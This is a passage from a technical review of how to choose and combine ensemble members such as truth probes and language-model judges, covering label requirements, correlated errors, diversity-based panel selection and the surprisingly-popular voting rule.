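A user could apply this method to truth probes by taking the labels from an easy task and the unlabelled statements from the hard one. However, the method looks for heads that are independent on the hard task, and a salient feature and truth may be correlated there. If they agree on 80% of statements, a head that follows truth and a head that follows the feature have a mutual information of 0.28 bits. The loss therefore penalises the pair of heads the user wants, and training may distort one of them to lower the penalty.

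### How many labels it takes to choose

Suppose a user has two members, one 90% accurate and the other 60%, and does not know which is which. Labels help identify the better member only on statements where the two disagree. If their errors are independent, only the better member is right on $0.9 \times 0.4 = 36\%$ of statements, and only the worse member on $0.1 \times 0.6 = 6\%$. They disagree on 42% of statements, and the better member is right on six out of seven of these.

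The user keeps the member that matches more labels and flips a coin if the members tie. The table compares labelling random statements with labelling only statements the members disagree on.

| Approximate risk of keeping the worse member | Labels on random statements | Labels on disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 5 | 1 |
| 5.5% | 10 | 3 |
| 2.4% | 15 | 5 |
| 1% | 20 | 7 |

Correlated errors can make it easier to choose between members. If the worse member repeats every mistake the better one makes, the better member is right whenever they disagree, so labeling a single disagreement is enough to identify it. The same correlation would make a vote between them less useful.

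A larger pool needs only a few more labels. If one of 128 members is 90% accurate and the others are 60% accurate, a standard probability bound shows that labeling 59 randomly chosen examples is enough to find the best member with 95% confidence, provided its errors are independent of each rival's. Doubling the pool adds about five labels. Lee and colleagues give a similar bound that depends only on the number of heads and the gap in accuracy between the best two.

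The number of labels needed to choose the best member depends much more on the gap in accuracy than on the size of the pool. Telling a member that is 90% accurate from one that is 85% accurate, with a 5% risk of error, takes about 235 labels on randomly chosen items if the two members' errors are independent, although the wrong choice lowers accuracy by only five percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are right. If 40% of them were wrong at random, as can happen when experts label specialised physics problems, keeping the risk at 5.5% would take roughly 120 labelled disagreements instead of three. If the labellers followed the same salient feature as the worse member, more labels would make the wrong choice more likely. Labels from an easy task are more reliable, but choosing with them works only if the member that does best on the easy task also does best on the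 hard one. Easy-task weighting depends on the same condition.

A few labels can also help a user choose how to combine members. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Which voting method worked better depended on whether errors were shared by most of the judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data.

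### Choosing a panel with many labels

With many labels, a user can also measure how the members' errors are related. Turkmen and colleagues use this to build a panel one model at a time, adding whichever model provides the most new information about the right answer. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_j$ the vote of candidate $j$ and $X_S$ the votes of the panel so far, with $E_j$ and $E_S$ for their error indicators. If errors do not depend on whether the statement is true or false, the information the candidate adds is

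$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S)$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises votes that repeat the panel's. The third, more surprisingly, rewards a candidate whose errors are related to the panel's.

The earlier pattern in which three members, each 80% accurate, err only in pairs shows how this can happen. With only two of these members, a user can do no better than 80%, but with all three, a user who knows the pattern can always be right. In bits, the third member adds

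$$0.278 - 0.365 + 0.722 = 0.635$$

If the errors were independent, it would add only 0.133.

A plain majority vote cannot use this extra information, so Turkmen and colleagues combine the votes by looking up which answer was more often right for each pattern of votes in the labelled data. They used 80% of the questions to choose the panel and build this lookup, and tested on the rest. On the medical questions, their best panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for panels of the most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU dataset, six models chosen by their method had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

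Adding more models eventually raised the error rate. All 13 models together had an error rate of about 17.1% on MMLU, while the best model alone had an error rate of 15.0% in one of the runs. Thirteen yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 labelled questions for learning the right answer for each pattern. This problem is separate from the copula error floor.

These gains were less than one percentage point and required thousands of labels from the same task. The method therefore suits a user who has a large labelled archive and wants a cheap panel for similar questions, but not a user who has no labels.

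### Choosing a panel without labels

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes choosing models that write differently, in the hope that they also fail differently. It compares the replies of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, using a measure based on file compression. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of reply $x$ and $C(xy)$ that of two replies joined together, their distance is

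$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If two replies compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together, the distance is $50/120 = 0.42$. If they shared no structure, they would take 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

Two replies can also look similar because they have the same length or use the same characters. To correct for this, the method shuffles the bytes of each reply 20 times, measures the distance again, and removes the part of the original distance that the shuffled replies predict. The rest reflects how the models order their text. A user can then pick the panel whose members differ most on this measure.

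The study tested five-member panels on ten sets of questions with known answers and compared them with random panels of similar accuracy. A panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it. These are the results per 100 questions.

| Panel | Correct | Wrong | No majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen for diversity | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| Similar accuracy, chosen at random | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

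The diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. The number of questions that all five members got wrong was lower by 0.39 per 100, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.72. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning reduced wrong answers by less.

Diversity may help less on yes-or-no questions. When a question has several wrong answers, members that err can split among them, which can prevent a wrong majority. On a yes-or-no question, they all give the same wrong answer, so diversity helps only if fewer members err on the same question.

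In practice, a user may also pick models that write differently partly because they are less accurate. The study controlled for accuracy by using labels to match each diverse panel with equally accurate random panels, which a user without labels cannot do.

### When diversity costs too much accuracy

The main objection to seeking diversity is that a weaker member can do more harm through its own errors than it prevents by being different. Take three members that are each 80% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.375. Under the copula, their majority vote is right about 83% of the time. Now replace one with a member of accuracy $q$ whose errors are independent of the others'. The two remaining members are both right on 70% of statements and split on 20%, and the new member decides the splits, so the vote is right with probability

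$$0.7 + 0.2q$$

This exceeds 83% only if $q$ is above 65%. A new member with 60% accuracy lowers the vote's accuracy to 82%, even though its errors are independent of the others'.

Turkmen and colleagues saw this when they tested a common selection rule that rewards accuracy and penalises similar votes but leaves out the third term of their formula. On the medical questions, the rule first chose a model with 83.1% accuracy, then added two with accuracies of 66.0% and 66.8%. As the panel grew, its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%, slightly higher than that of a panel made up of the most accurate models.

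The objection does not apply when diversity doesn't reduce accuracy, as in the comparison of panels with equally accurate members. It also matters less if the user keeps only one member. In Diversify and Disambiguate, a useless head takes a few labels to rule out, but it has no vote in the final answer. A weak member is harmless too if its errors are independent and the votes are optimally weighted.

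Another exception occurs when the test data hide a salient feature. In the earlier example, a member that followed the feature scored about 98% on the test but only 60% in later use. A member that follows truth and is 90% accurate everywhere would have been the better choice, despite its lower test score.

### Using predictions about other voters

The majority of an ensemble may be wrong even when every member is worth keeping. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that can side with a minority. Each voter answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

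Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect most others to get it wrong, while people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high, and the actual share falls short of it. This makes the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly popular one.

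Confidence cannot replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with simplified versions of two questions that have identical votes and confidences but different right answers.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
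| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Share of "yes" votes predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| Share of "yes" votes predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. The predictions make it easy, because "yes" gets fewer votes than anyone predicts on the first question and more than anyone predicts on the second.

The guarantee requires that an answer gets more votes when it is right than it would if it were wrong, even if it wins a majority in both cases. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% if it were. Voters know both figures but not which case is real, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so in a large group the actual share is 60%, below every prediction. Voters must also report honestly, and some must have evidence for the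 right answer. If nobody does, the vote would be the same in both cases, and the rule could not identify the right answer.

With human voters, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting over 490 items. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general-knowledge questions. On most of those questions, people predicted a nearly even split, and when the prediction is exactly 50%, the rule is the same as majority voting.

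Probes do not predict what other probes will say, so a user would have to estimate such predictions from how often the probes agree. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this with language models. They prove that if errors are independent and every model does at least as well as guessing, the rule gives the right answer no larger an average lead than a majority vote does. They explain that the rule corrects a bias in human crowds, and that capable language models have less of this bias.

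Ai and colleagues then developed weights based on accuracies estimated from agreement, and an inverse version of the rule. These methods beat majority voting on three datasets, one from a maternal-health programme. Like CARE, however, they can track a salient feature instead of truth.

Asking language models to predict other models' answers has not worked reliably either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models what percentage of language models would answer yes to each question. They drew 25 answers from each model and compared five ways of combining them on four sets of yes-or-no questions. No method consistently beat a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, every method performed at about chance.

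On 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Individual models were right on only about 10% to 28% of these questions, so reversing a model's own answers would also have scored well. On the other question sets, the reversed rule scored at or near chance. A user without labels would not know whether to follow the rule or reverse it, so the 80% result does not justify reversing it.

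The models predicted one another's answers better than they judged which answers were correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, to test whether they would agree when no answer was correct. Some pairs still agreed well above chance, with chance-corrected agreement as high as 0.35. Such shared tendencies can make an answer popular for reasons unrelated to truth.

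In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the rule and several related scoring methods with four language models on 871 code-review items. All of the methods were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, but the related methods reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues likewise suggest using predicted consensus to decide which questions need an outside check, instead of to choose the answer.
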